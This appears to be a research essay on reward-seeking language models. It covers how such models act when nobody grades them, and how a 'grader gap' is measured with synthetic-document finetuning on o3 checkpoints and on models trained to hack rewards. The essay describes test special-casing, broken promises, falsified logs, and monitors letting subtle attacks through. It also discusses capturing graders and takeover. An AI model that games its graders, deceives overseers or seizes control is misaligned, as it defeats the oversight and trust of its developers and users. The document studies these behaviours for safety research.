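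Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a clever oracle might tamper with it. Wei Dai, whose *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* prompted the exchange, suggested using a very simple machine that stores the oracle's answer and later measures how far it is from a result that others obtained without seeing the answer. Another participant replied that training wouldn't select for tampering, so the real question was what goal the trained oracle would have.

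The oracle's error, like the coding agent's score, can mean the true figure or the recorded one. Even a model that minimises the true error might do so by changing the outcome to fit its prediction. The designers need a model that minimises its error while ignoring any influence it has over the right answer. The discussion ended in doubt about whether training would produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent" like this.

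### The same objective by accident

Dai's main point is that an erasure just means that a session has become a training episode. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano likewise says that a learner "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly" is technically much the same as an ordinary one that solves a problem with help from labelled examples. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the design works with a plain sequence predictor, which has no reward function. A hypothetical objective can therefore come from updating a model on some episodes and using it in others, even if the model isn't a sophisticated agent and no designer intended the objective.

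The company experiment gives only limited support for expecting this in deployed models, because the network couldn't tell which of its answers people would read. Christiano's guarantee also depends on the system not knowing which episodes will be labeled. If the operators pick those episodes at random after the system has acted, it can't behave well only in them. A deployed model often has good evidence that nobody will grade it, and these designs don't show that it would ignore that evidence.

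Rubi and Johannes distinguish two ways an oracle could ignore its readers. It might know that people read its answers but aim only to be right about a world in which they don't, or it might falsely believe that nobody reads them. They expect the first kind of oracle to be much easier to train but would prefer the second, because an AI that doesn't know it has readers can't plan around them. A counterfactual reward-seeker that knows it is ungraded resembles the first kind.

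The assistant also lacks the oracle's main protection. No one reads the oracle's scored answers, so it gains nothing from persuasion. A person or a language model with a rubric usually reads the assistant's graded replies, so training can reward it for being persuasive. It then gives real users text that it wrote to impress someone else. The café owner may notice this, since they asked not to get open praise, whereas an agent seeking present approval would have tailored its flattery to them.

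## What it would do when nothing is being graded

Most of a deployed agent's work never gets a score, but a counterfactual reward-seeker still does that work in the way it thinks a grader would score highly. Its behavior therefore depends on its beliefs about that hypothetical grader, and some sessions give it little to base those beliefs on.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a chain of bicycle shops asks a coding agent to speed up a stock report that takes forty seconds to load. The agent could rewrite the slow database query, which would cut the wait to about four seconds. It could show everyone a copy saved once a day, which would load almost instantly but mean shops sometimes sell bicycles they no longer have. Or it could explain the problem and ask how fresh the figures need to be.

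The agent first recognises the kind of task. A request to speed up a slow function in a repository looks like many tasks from its training.

Next, the agent works out how graders scored such tasks. It can't remember its scores, because a model doesn't observe them during training. But training strengthened some beliefs because acting on them led to high scores. The agent may also have read about how developers train models, or may find hints in the prompt. Suppose it believes that a timer and some correctness tests scored every speed-up task, and that in 30% of them a language model also read the code. The tests always ran on the same fixed database, so a saved copy of the report passed them.

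It then picks the conduct with the highest expected score.

| Conduct | Score from timer and tests | Score if a reviewer also reads the code | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the query | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.715 |
| Show a saved copy | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.785 |
| Explain and ask | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.260 |

The agent shows the saved copy, but it would rewrite the query if it put the chance of a reviewer above about 42%. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes the same split in how models reason about special-casing. One model refrains because graders would probably catch it, and another goes ahead because it concludes the trick would score higher.

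The agent needn't spell out this reasoning every time. Redwood Research points out that a model can store most of it as habit, provided its behavior still tends to serve the goal. The habit differs from a reflex because it would change if the agent learned something new about the grader. The agent never needs to know whether anyone will grade the current session.

### Five agents in the same session

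Even if the agent becomes sure that nobody is watching, it shows the saved copy. Deleting the logs wouldn't help it, because the grader it imagines sees whatever graders saw in training. It also doesn't ask the shops for a rating, because asking could only lower the score.

This steadiness is sometimes useful. If the training graders were careful, the agent keeps to their standard even in sessions no one will read. For example, developers might use one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking monitor to report the other copy's misbehavior, because hiding it gains the monitor nothing and could reduce its reward if the case appeared in training. A counterfactual seeker would report the misbehavior even if it were certain the case would never appear in training. But it would also let through an attack too subtle for its imagined grader to recognise, because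 the grader would mistake the report for a false alarm and score it badly.

Telling the agent "this session is not graded" should usually have little or no effect. An agent that imagines someone imposing a grade on the session has no reason to change its behavior. An agent that imagines the most likely way it could still be in training may treat the sentence as a clue. Developers who put those words in a training prompt are probably testing what a model does when it thinks nobody will check, so their grader probably reads the code. If the sentence raises the agent's estimate of the chance of a reviewer from 30% to 60%, the expected score for the saved copy falls to 0.62 and the expected score for the rewritten query rises to 0.73, so the agent behaves better after being told it is ungraded.

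The shops get stale figures because their database changes and the training database never did. In general, the agent neglects in real work whatever the grader failed to check, which may matter a great deal there.

| Agent | Becomes sure nobody is watching | Could give up score to get graded | Believes the session isn't graded | Knows of a flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward-seeker | Acts the same | Declines | Changes little | Exploits it |
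| Received-reward seeker | Looks for a way to get graded | Accepts, if a score beats having none | Tries to change that, or has no preference | Exploits it while grading is possible |
| Credence-weighted seeker | Relies more on its other motives | Usually declines | Relies on its other motives | Exploits it if grading seems likely |
| Intent-aligned agent | Acts the same | Declines | Acts the same | Avoids it, and may report it |
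| Schemer | Pursues its later goal if that seems safe | Accepts only if that helps its goal | Drops the score, but still avoids getting caught | Exploits it when a high score is useful |

The intent-aligned agent and the counterfactual seeker behave almost identically in every column except the last. Consistent behavior in ungraded sessions is therefore evidence of reward-seeking only if a grader would reward the behavior and the customer wouldn't want it. A schemer that is never sure it is unwatched could also behave like the counterfactual seeker in every column.

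### When no grader comes to mind

Suppose the owner of the bicycle chain asks whether to sell the business to a rival who employs her brother. No test can check the answer, and perhaps no training task was much like it. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeker would guess how someone might check such work and try to do well across the range of possible criteria. If training penalised long answers and the graders were careless, a short answer with little effort behind it might be the most likely to score well.

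An agent that is unsure which of many graders would score its answer has little reason to exploit the quirks of any one of them. Suppose it thinks 25 graders are equally likely, and each one's rating of a given answer contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, plus an error that all of them share. Averaging across the graders reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the shared error unchanged. The agent therefore favors whatever most graders overrate, perhaps confidence and polish.

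This prediction is much weaker than the one about the stock report. It specifies that the owner will get advice that looks good to a typical checker, but not what is wrong with that advice. A model that had merely picked up a habit of writing polished answers would do much the same.

Redwood Research still considers this kind of work a serious danger, mainly because AI safety research and strategy are hard to check. It calls the result "Potemkin work", after the fake villages built for show. Research that makes AI systems more capable should suffer less, since experiments show fairly quickly whether performance has improved. So if an agent does good work only where someone might check it, it could speed up capabilities research while giving developers false confidence in their safety plans.

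### When graders disagree

An agent can also think of several graders in one session. Højmark and colleagues define the grader broadly enough to include a monitor that watches a model in deployment, and the monitor's standards may differ from those of the test script or the customer.

Suppose the bicycle chain also uses the model to answer customers' emails. In training, a company rubric scored some replies from 0 to 1, and customers rated others from 0 to 10. A stiff reply that applies the refund policy would get 0.9 from the rubric and 4 from a customer. A friendly reply that bends the policy would get 0.5 and 7. If the agent thinks the two graders are equally likely and uses the raw numbers, the friendly reply averages 3.75 and the stiff one 2.45. If it first divides the customer ratings by 10, the stiff reply averages 0.65 and the friendly one 0.60.

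The idea of a counterfactual score doesn't determine which average is right. Training might have settled this if the model often couldn't tell which grader was scoring it and had to learn a compromise. But if each grader came with its own recognisable kind of task, the training updates would have compared rubric scores only with rubric scores and ratings only with ratings, so the model would never have learned how to weigh one against the other. Its reply would then depend on which kind of training task the email resembled more, and a small change in wording could switch it from one reply to the other.

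### Far from training

The hardest version of this problem is Alex Turner's case of an AI that copies itself to an outside server just before an explosion destroys its lab. A counterfactual seeker probably wouldn't choose to escape, because almost any grader would give an unauthorised escape a very low score, but a thief could still copy it to an outside server.

Suppose the thief asks the stolen model for ransomware. If the agent acts for the score that its old reward model would output, it refuses, as it learned to do in training. The explosion doesn't change this, because a function still has a value for a given input even if no computer stores the function. If the agent instead acts for whoever would grade this session, the obvious candidate is now the thief, so the agent writes the ransomware. If it cares about the number in a particular machine that no longer exists, its goal doesn't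 determine what it does.

Paul Christiano limited his claim to typical sessions, but he also argued that developers could correct a model that stops doing anything like maximising reward in unfamiliar circumstances. People will probably rate its behavior there as worse, and developers will then train on those sessions. This works when a strange request arrives through the developer's own service, but it can't work when a stolen model runs on the thief's server, or when the conduct looks fine to everyone who reads the session.

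### Training on samples of deployed work

Developers can make the hypothetical score real for some deployed sessions by grading them. Suppose a company handles a million sessions a day, draws one in a thousand at random after they end, and trains on their scores. Every session then has the hypothetical score that Christiano described, and a thousand of them receive a real one. This training will correct an agent's mistaken beliefs about the grader. For example, if the new graders check the stock report against the shops' live data, training will soon favor rewriting the query.

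Grading a random sample of real deployment sessions also restores training pressure on an agent that stops pursuing score when it is confident that nobody is grading. An agent that follows its other motives when it is 99.9% confident judges the odds correctly, but when doing so lowers its score in a sampled session, training updates it on that session. Random sampling still can't distinguish a received-reward seeker from a counterfactual one, since neither can affect which sessions are sampled.

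In rare situations, the grade is almost always hypothetical. A situation that arises in one session in a million comes up about once a day at this company, but the draw selects it only about once every three years. Sessions that customers keep out of training never enter the draw.

Redwood Research expects companies to train agents on their work in deployment, because poor work makes their products less useful. It thinks this gives the agent a clear score to pursue and less reason to reflect on what it should want instead. But it also expects developers to mostly train away the misbehavior they notice, which may leave the motive in place and make the remaining misbehavior harder to spot. Long real-world tasks may also teach the agent to care about whether anyone ever discovers a hack. And if the company scores each action by how much it contributes to the success of the whole deployment,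 the agent may come to treat the deployment as one episode.

### Would it seize its grader?

Christiano thought that under nearly every interpretation of "reward", a model seeking it would try to seize power, because a model that wants a good evaluation can gain by controlling what its evaluators see. If developers then trained the model not to take over the data centre, he thought they could end up with one that takes it over and keeps it. Ngo objected that getting high reward by taking over the training system is very different from getting it by performing tasks. He thought the claim that a model trained on tasks would move on to takeover was a specific hypothesis that needed its own defence.

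How a counterfactual seeker behaves when nothing is being graded depends on which version of the score it cares about, as it did with rewriting the script and forging the log. An agent that cares about what the physical process would produce gains by capturing the grader, even in a session that nobody will grade, so it might tamper with a script that was never going to run. If the score is a fixed function, the agent gains nothing by capturing the grader, but it may still want to mislead its evaluators, as Christiano described. Only an agent that cares about the original grader's verdict on what really happened has no reason to capture the grader or mislead its evaluators.

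Even that agent may seek power because it is useful for the task. If the task is to raise the bicycle shop chain's profits over a year, and the grader would look only at the accounts, control over suppliers and bank passwords could help the agent score well.

The agent that cares about the physical process also has to weigh the risk. Suppose a successful capture yields a score of 1 and a failed one yields 0. An agent that expects 0.9 from ordinary work will attempt a capture only if its chance of success is above 90%, while an agent that is stuck on a task and expects 0.3 will try at anything above 30%. This fits Redwood Research's expectation that the first attempts may be brazen efforts by reward-seekers to rescue a failing episode. As agents become more capable, their chances of success rise, and eventually even an agent doing well at its task has a reason to try.

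Redwood Research hopes to detect reward-seeking agents early with honest tests. One test truthfully offers a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares about the score a fixed function would assign would leave the reward setting alone even if it believed the offer, so a model can pass this test and still be a counterfactual reward-seeker.

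The length of an episode matters too. Redwood Research thinks a model rewarded after building a single training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode might. It suggests giving such models smaller tasks, though they would then work together somewhat less well.

Agents running in many short sessions could still combine their efforts, but reward-seekers may be bad at this. In a March 2026 essay, Redwood Research argues that they will probably follow causal decision theory, which means choosing an action only for what it causes. They would break promises that nothing enforces and betray copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, because training removes any tendency to give up reward in one episode to gain it in another. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, since AIs that had taken over the reward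 system could reward everyone who helped them using almost none of their resources. That prospect would attract a received-reward seeker, but not an agent that wants a good verdict from the original grader.

A similar difficulty arises if a reward-seeker secretly starts an unmonitored copy of itself. Redwood Research says the copy would not expect to be trained and might have no reason to help the original, though it might still help out of habit. A counterfactual reward-seeker in the copy's position would still act for the score it imagined a grader giving. If it imagined the developers reading its transcript, it would expect to score best by reporting the agent that launched it.

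### Incentives from elsewhere

One argument that reward-seekers are safer than schemers is that developers control the rewards. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which Redwood Research published in February 2026, questions that argument. A rival country might announce that it will later reinforce AI systems that helped it, or that it will run many copies of a model in simulated deployments under a different reward. Developers have fairly tight control over their own rewards, but they can't stop others from making competing offers. A reward-seeker that responded to those offers could act like a schemer, for instance by letting attacks through while serving as a monitor.

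The essay gives reasons to doubt that models would respond to distant incentives. Training applied local pressures, which would have selected against a model that gave up immediate reward for a distant promise. But a distant party can avoid that conflict by asking a model only for things that don't reduce its immediate reward. If a monitor sees an attack that its developers could never recognise, it may expect the same score whether or not it reports the attack, so even a faint outside incentive could determine which it does.

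Counterfactual seekers differ sharply in how they act when nothing is being graded. Suppose a monitoring session looks just like a million ungraded sessions, ten of the developers' training episodes and ninety simulations run by the rival. A credence-weighted seeker puts the chance that it is being graded at about 0.01%, and largely ignores both graders. An agent that conditions on being in training excludes the million ungraded sessions, which leaves a 90% chance that its grader is the rival. Because it disregards how unlikely grading is, a hundred graded cases in a million are enough to determine what it does, and whoever runs most of them has the most influence. An agent that cares about the score from one particular reward model isn't affected, however many simulations the rival runs.

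The rival's position is weaker in practice than these numbers suggest, because it would need to copy the model or predict its behavior, build convincing simulations, and get the model to believe that they exist. Redwood Research considers the threat plausible but quite uncertain. One remedy it proposes is to train several copies of a model in situations that look identical, using reward functions written by different people, and to deploy only the copy trained on the developers' reward function. If the model knows about this arrangement, it has evidence that a deployed copy should pursue only the developers' rewards.

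### When the agent reconsiders its goal

These predictions assume that the agent's goal stays the same during deployment. Redwood Research doubts that goals of this kind are stable once a capable agent starts to think about them. Concepts such as reward fit many situations badly, and it is unclear how an agent that wants reward should treat full control over the reward process. Any long-term goals mixed in with the desire for reward also have an advantage, because they give the agent a reason to make sure its later versions share its aims, while caring only about the current episode does not.

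Strong evidence that no reward exists can trigger this kind of reflection. An agent that wants to receive reward and learns that nobody trains on its sessions has to decide what it wants now. That discovery is less likely to unsettle a counterfactual seeker, since its goal never required anyone to assign the score. It could still ask why it should care about a score that nobody will ever assign, which its goal doesn't explain.

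The agent has a practical reason not to dwell on the question at work. Most graders would take marks off for a long digression about its own purposes in the middle of speeding up a stock report. It has less reason to hold back in long, ambitious tasks that call for open-ended thought, and none if it thinks in a form that it expects no grader to read.

Even a rare change of goal could matter. If each of a thousand copies has an independent 0.1% chance of settling on an ambitious long-term aim, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Redwood Research worries that such a copy could then win over others through shared memory files, chat channels or code. A counterfactual seeker that found a note urging it to join would consider how a grader would score joining, and would normally refuse. But unless it expected a grader to reward it for reporting the note, it might only ignore it and leave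 it in the file for the next copy.

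## Measuring whether a model acts on what it thinks a grader rewards

A model that acts for a grader's score should change its behavior when it learns something new about the grader, even if the task and the user's wishes stay the same. The easiest way to test this is to describe a made-up grader in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* does this with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved partway through training. The model has to output a number, and a field labelled "reward" hints that an odd number will score well, which conflicts with the direct instruction. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, as well as the released o3, which also had safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint most often under every wording of the instructions.

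The model's response depended on the name of the field, not just on how conspicuous the hint was. It ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", but over the course of training it increasingly followed the hint when the field was named "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a deliberately unreadable programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone. It still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned.

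The researchers then added threats to the prompt. In one variant, they stated what percentage of responses would be checked against the user's instructions. This changed the model's behavior a little, but the model still sometimes followed the hint when it was almost certain to get caught. In another variant, they stated that a human would read the model's reasoning after any violation. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, often after deciding that the threat was a bluff.

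So the experimenters couldn't set the model's beliefs just by stating them in the prompt. If a model follows the hint despite being told that the audit rate is 99%, it may not care about audits, or it may not believe they will happen.

Højmark and colleagues had the same problem with a more careful version of the test. They gave models short Python tasks with a note saying that the grader preferred one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Early and late o3 checkpoints both favored the grader's style. The team had expected this preference to grow with training, but it didn't do so consistently. Rejecting the method for that reason alone would be circular, but the results for GPT-5.5 are a better reason. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 points over one rival and 40 over the other. After the team added a one-line label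 suggesting a hidden task, it slightly favored the rival in both cases. In one transcript, it raised the possibility that the conflict was a "trap".

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The team's main method, synthetic document finetuning, changes the model's background knowledge without changing the prompt. For each invented claim, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict this text, which totals about 10 million tokens (word fragments) per claim. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

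The claims concern three trivial choices in Python that don't affect whether the code is correct: whether to build a list with a compact "comprehension" or a loop, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. The claimed preference can come from the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law. The law serves as a control because it should matter little to a coding model.

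Teaching a model one such belief isn't enough, because the model may assume that other authorities share the preference, as in the belief transfer described earlier. In early trials, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. The shift was about the same size whichever authority the documents described, so the team couldn't use it to tell which one the model was trying to please.

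The team therefore trains two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and a rival authority $D$ prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. As Højmark and colleagues define it, the grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = r_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - r_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $r_f$ is the share of answers that have the feature, and the brackets show what the copy has learned about the grader $G$ and the rival.

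Suppose a model normally writes comprehensions half the time. Learning what the grader prefers moves that rate by 25 points, and learning what users prefer moves it by 10. The copy that learns that the grader likes comprehensions and users don't writes them $50+25-10=65\%$ of the time. The copy that learns the reverse writes them $50-25+10=35\%$ of the time, so the gap is 30 points. If reading many documents about comprehensions also makes the model think of them more often, adding 5 points to both copies' rates, the rates become 70% and 40% and the gap is still 30 points.

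In this simple additive picture, the gap is twice the difference between the grader's influence and the rival's. When the rival is the user, the gap is positive for a reward-seeker and negative for an intent-aligned agent. It is zero for an agent that acts on reflex and ignores both, but also for an agent that gives the grader and the user equal weight. Alex Mallen's mistaken assistant, which believes that users want whatever the grader rewards, learns from the documents that they don't. If it accepts this, it should side with the user.

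### Models with a known loyalty

To check the method on models with known loyalties, the team finetuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. They then measured the gaps between the authority each copy had learned to please and three other authorities. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right loyalty for all three copies. For example, the model trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap between the grader and the user on comprehensions.

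The method did less well on three more complicated sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its priority least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. Compared with the original, the user-pleasing model's gap moved towards the user on all four sets of tasks. The explanation is plausible, though the team offered it after seeing the result. It suggests that the method is more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for determining which authority a single model puts first.

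### The gap over a training run

The most important comparison of this kind covers four checkpoints from the same o3 run, none of which had received safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 models, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority it had read about.

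The rise varied by task. It was clear on short Python tasks, but the gap between grader and user probably shrank on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. Ten of the 14 sets embed the code in a situation such as falsifying a compliance report, and in those sets the rise was clear in 20 of 30 comparisons. The stated uncertainty mostly reflects the number of answers sampled, because the team finetuned each model only once. When they repeated one finetuning five times on a smaller model, the final rates were between 82% and 86%, a small range compared with most of the gaps, but the five runs shared most of their documents.

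The gap may be larger at the late checkpoint simply because that checkpoint is better at remembering the documents. Both checkpoints answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the late one mentioned what it had learned more often while coding. In the longest reasoning traces on the ten added sets, the share that mentioned it rose from about 1% to 11%. The team repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled an authority's preference, and the average gap still rose. This check is limited because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets.

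When the models did recall a preference, it was almost always the grader's. This could be part of reward-seeking, since an agent that wants a high score has reason to think about who awards it. It could also be that coding brings graders to mind more readily than company executives or EU law. The team suggests testing conflicts between the grader's preferences and Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to code, but hasn't yet done so.

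### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks matter little, so the team also tested honesty. They made one copy of the model believe that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

In one test, Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a particular editing tool to finish its task, but to get the necessary access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

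| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team usually reports gaps in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one.

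The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the finetuning as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested only that copy would see it keep its word 91% of the time and might attribute this to its values.

The pattern was the same in a second test, Log Falsification, in which the model suffers some loss unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The model's beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early checkpoint but a large difference to the late one.

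Some transcripts contain explicit reasoning about the grader. In one, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. Its reasoning continued, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It concluded that the unit tests would fail, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. The team chose this transcript because it is striking, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

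### Reward hackers from another laboratory

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained to reward-hack, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both were trained on coding problems scored only by unit tests, and learned to edit the tests. If that was all they learned, new beliefs about quotation marks or loops shouldn't affect them more than they affect the original models.

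| Model | Mean grader gap on comprehensions, original | Same, reward hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gpt-oss-120b result is good evidence that training on a narrow hack can produce a broader tendency to do what graders reward. The documents never mention editing tests, and a reflex for editing tests wouldn't make a model adopt whichever style it had just learned graders like.

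The result for Kimi K2.5 is in the same direction but much weaker. Redwood Research had independently noticed that this model learned to seek reward more slowly and reasoned about it less openly, which fits the smaller gap. There are also more mundane explanations. The documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. On Broken Promises Coding, Kimi K2.5 almost never caught errors in its code regardless of what it had learned, so the team could learn nothing from that feature.

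### What finetuning disturbs

All these measurements come from finetuned copies of the models, but the conclusions are about the originals. Højmark and colleagues assume that finetuning changes only the intended beliefs, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare the copies with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

Some of their own checks suggest that the finetuning changes more. Before it, the three models with known loyalties acted for the right authority in 67% to 72% of cases on a separate test. Afterwards they did so in 37% to 46% of cases, although the right authority still came well ahead of the others. The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker had learned to edit test files, but after finetuning it did so only 2% of the time, the same as the original model. It still hacked in another way, passing a deliberately impossible test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original.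 Finetuning thus seems to weaken the dispositions the method is meant to measure, which would make a small gap harder to interpret, though a large one would be more impressive.

Weak recall causes a similar problem. Models that answered questions about the documents correctly often didn't think of them while working, especially on complicated tasks. Direct questions were also an imperfect test of recall. The leadership-pleasing model correctly said what EU law preferred only 27% of the time after learning about both authorities, but 100% of the time after training on the EU documents alone. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's, reasoning that the leadership would want to hear it.

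The team had to adjust the documents and training settings many times before the method worked. On a new model, a gap near zero could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the finetuning didn't work. Validating the method on models with known loyalties shows only whether it picks the right authority, not whether a gap of 60 points means twice as much reward-seeking as a gap of 30. These models were also trained on a fairly small set of examples, so they may have learned their loyalties only superficially.

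The team observed the rise over training in only one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. An authority the team didn't include, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might also influence the model more than the grader does.

Future models may also recognise the documents as false. The team searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one, in which a reward hacker wondered whether what it knew about grading was a red herring. The search would have missed any doubts that a model did not express.

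### Awareness of a grader

A less invasive approach is to look for thoughts about grading in the original model's reasoning. Across a set of tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints openly reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%, so a model can act for a grader without mentioning one. Both rates stayed roughly flat between the two checkpoints, while the grader gap rose.

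Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor reading activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Anthropic investigated this further in its system card for Claude Fable 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), the model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and seemed to be actively exploiting the grader in about 6%. In most of the rest of that 24%, the model apparently just expected to be graded, which an honest model in training might reasonably do.

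Anthropic also suppressed these representations during training tasks, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. This is closer to what the grader gap measures, because it shows that thoughts about the grader affect what the model does. However, Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial. The model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior. Suppressing the idea of a grader also doesn't show what the model would have done if the grader had rewarded different things.

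### Honest tests

Redwood Research proposes a more direct approach using the honest tests mentioned earlier, which truthfully offer a model control over its own reward. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it realises that developers might then not deploy it. A schemer has a reason to decline, because it can reach its later goal only if they deploy it.

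The model also has to believe the offer. As far as it can tell, the developers might stop it as soon as it tries to access the reward setting, then train it not to try again. Developers could build a record of keeping their word to models, or train models to be more trusting, but Redwood Research isn't confident that either would work. A model that passes an honest test may therefore be well-meaning, or it may just distrust the offer.

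*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows how hard it can be to identify a model's motive from its behavior. In the comments, one reader argued that the environment works much like an honest test, because only a model that cares about reward on the current episode would take such obvious bait, and a schemer would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers disagreed, saying of the model's motive that "we can't tell what it is". The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint, so it may not have thought it was exposing anything. It also hadn't yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think that exposure would have serious consequences for it. Almost any mention of reward led it to speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think.

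Redwood Research expects developers to notice a reward-seeker anyway, for instance because it makes a clumsy attempt to seize its reward signal. A model that seeks reward only in the current episode has little reason to wait for a better chance or to avoid being caught afterwards. Such an attempt would show that something is wrong with the model's motives, but developers might still not know which motive was behind it.

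### Crossing two beliefs

The grader gap has a similar limit. A model will change its behavior when the grader's preferences change, whether it wants the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Received-reward seekers, credence-weighted seekers and counterfactual reward-seekers will all do this too, as long as they think someone may be grading. The late o3 checkpoint often thought so. In one transcript, it guessed that it might be in a training environment, recalled that graders liked single quotes, and used them throughout. The 78-point gap on broken promises is therefore consistent with all three kinds of reward-seeker.

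To separate them, an experimenter would also have to change whether the model believes that grading happens. The design below is an inference from the definitions of these agents, and Højmark and colleagues did not run it. It needs four copies of a model instead of two. The documents vary what the grader prefers, with users always preferring the opposite. They also vary whether the developer scores every session with a commercial customer or never scores any. All four copies then get the same request from a commercial customer. The quantities of interest are the grader gap when the model believes in grading, the gap when it doesn't, and the difference between them:

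$$\Delta = \text{gap}_{\text{graded}} - \text{gap}_{\text{ungraded}}$$

The gaps in the next table are invented, but their signs and relative sizes follow from the definitions. The last column adds an option that makes grading more likely but lowers the score, as pleading for a rating does in the coding example.

| Agent | Gap if it believes sessions are graded | Gap if it believes they aren't | $\Delta$ | Gives up score to get graded |
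|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward-seeker | +60 | +60 | 0 | No |
| Received-reward seeker | +60 | 0 | 60 | Yes, if it prefers a score to none |
| Credence-weighted seeker that also wants to please users | +60 | −20 | 80 | Usually not |
| Schemer | +60 | 0, if it feels safe | 60 | Only if that helps its goal |
| Intent-aligned agent | −30 | −30 | 0 | No |
| Agent with a reflex | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

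The counterfactual reward-seeker is the only agent here that keeps a large positive gap when it believes nobody is grading. Habit couldn't produce this result, because the model would be following a preference it had only just learned. Most observations of deployed models don't rule out habit, which could also explain why an agent special-cases tests in an ungraded session.

The main danger is a false positive. A model that recalls what the grader likes but fails to recall, while it works, that nobody is grading will also show a large gap in both conditions. This could easily happen, because recall can be weak. Asking the model afterwards whether anyone was grading wouldn't rule this out, because models often answer such questions correctly without using the knowledge in their work. A better check would be to train a model to pursue the score only when it expects grading, then put it through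 the same procedure. Its gap should disappear when it learns that nobody grades these sessions. If the gap remains, the documents are failing to make the model act on that fact.

The model may also remember the claim but not fully believe it. A received-reward seeker that thinks there is any fixed chance of grading, however small, ranks ordinary options the same way a counterfactual seeker does. The design needs the last column because the gaps alone can't distinguish the two unless the model is certain that nobody is grading. To test for a credence-weighted seeker, the experimenter could vary the stated chance of grading from one session in two to one in fifty to one in a thousand. In the earlier coding example, when the chance drops from one in fifty to one in a thousand, such an agent must care roughly twenty times as much about the score to keep special-casing the tests. Its gap should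 therefore shrink at some point as the chance falls, while a counterfactual seeker's gap stays the same.

The documents would need careful balancing, because a company that never scores its commercial sessions might seem not to care about their quality, and a model could change its style for that reason. The documents for the ungraded world could therefore describe other ways the company looks after its customers. Both sets of documents should also use the same words to describe what the grader rewards.

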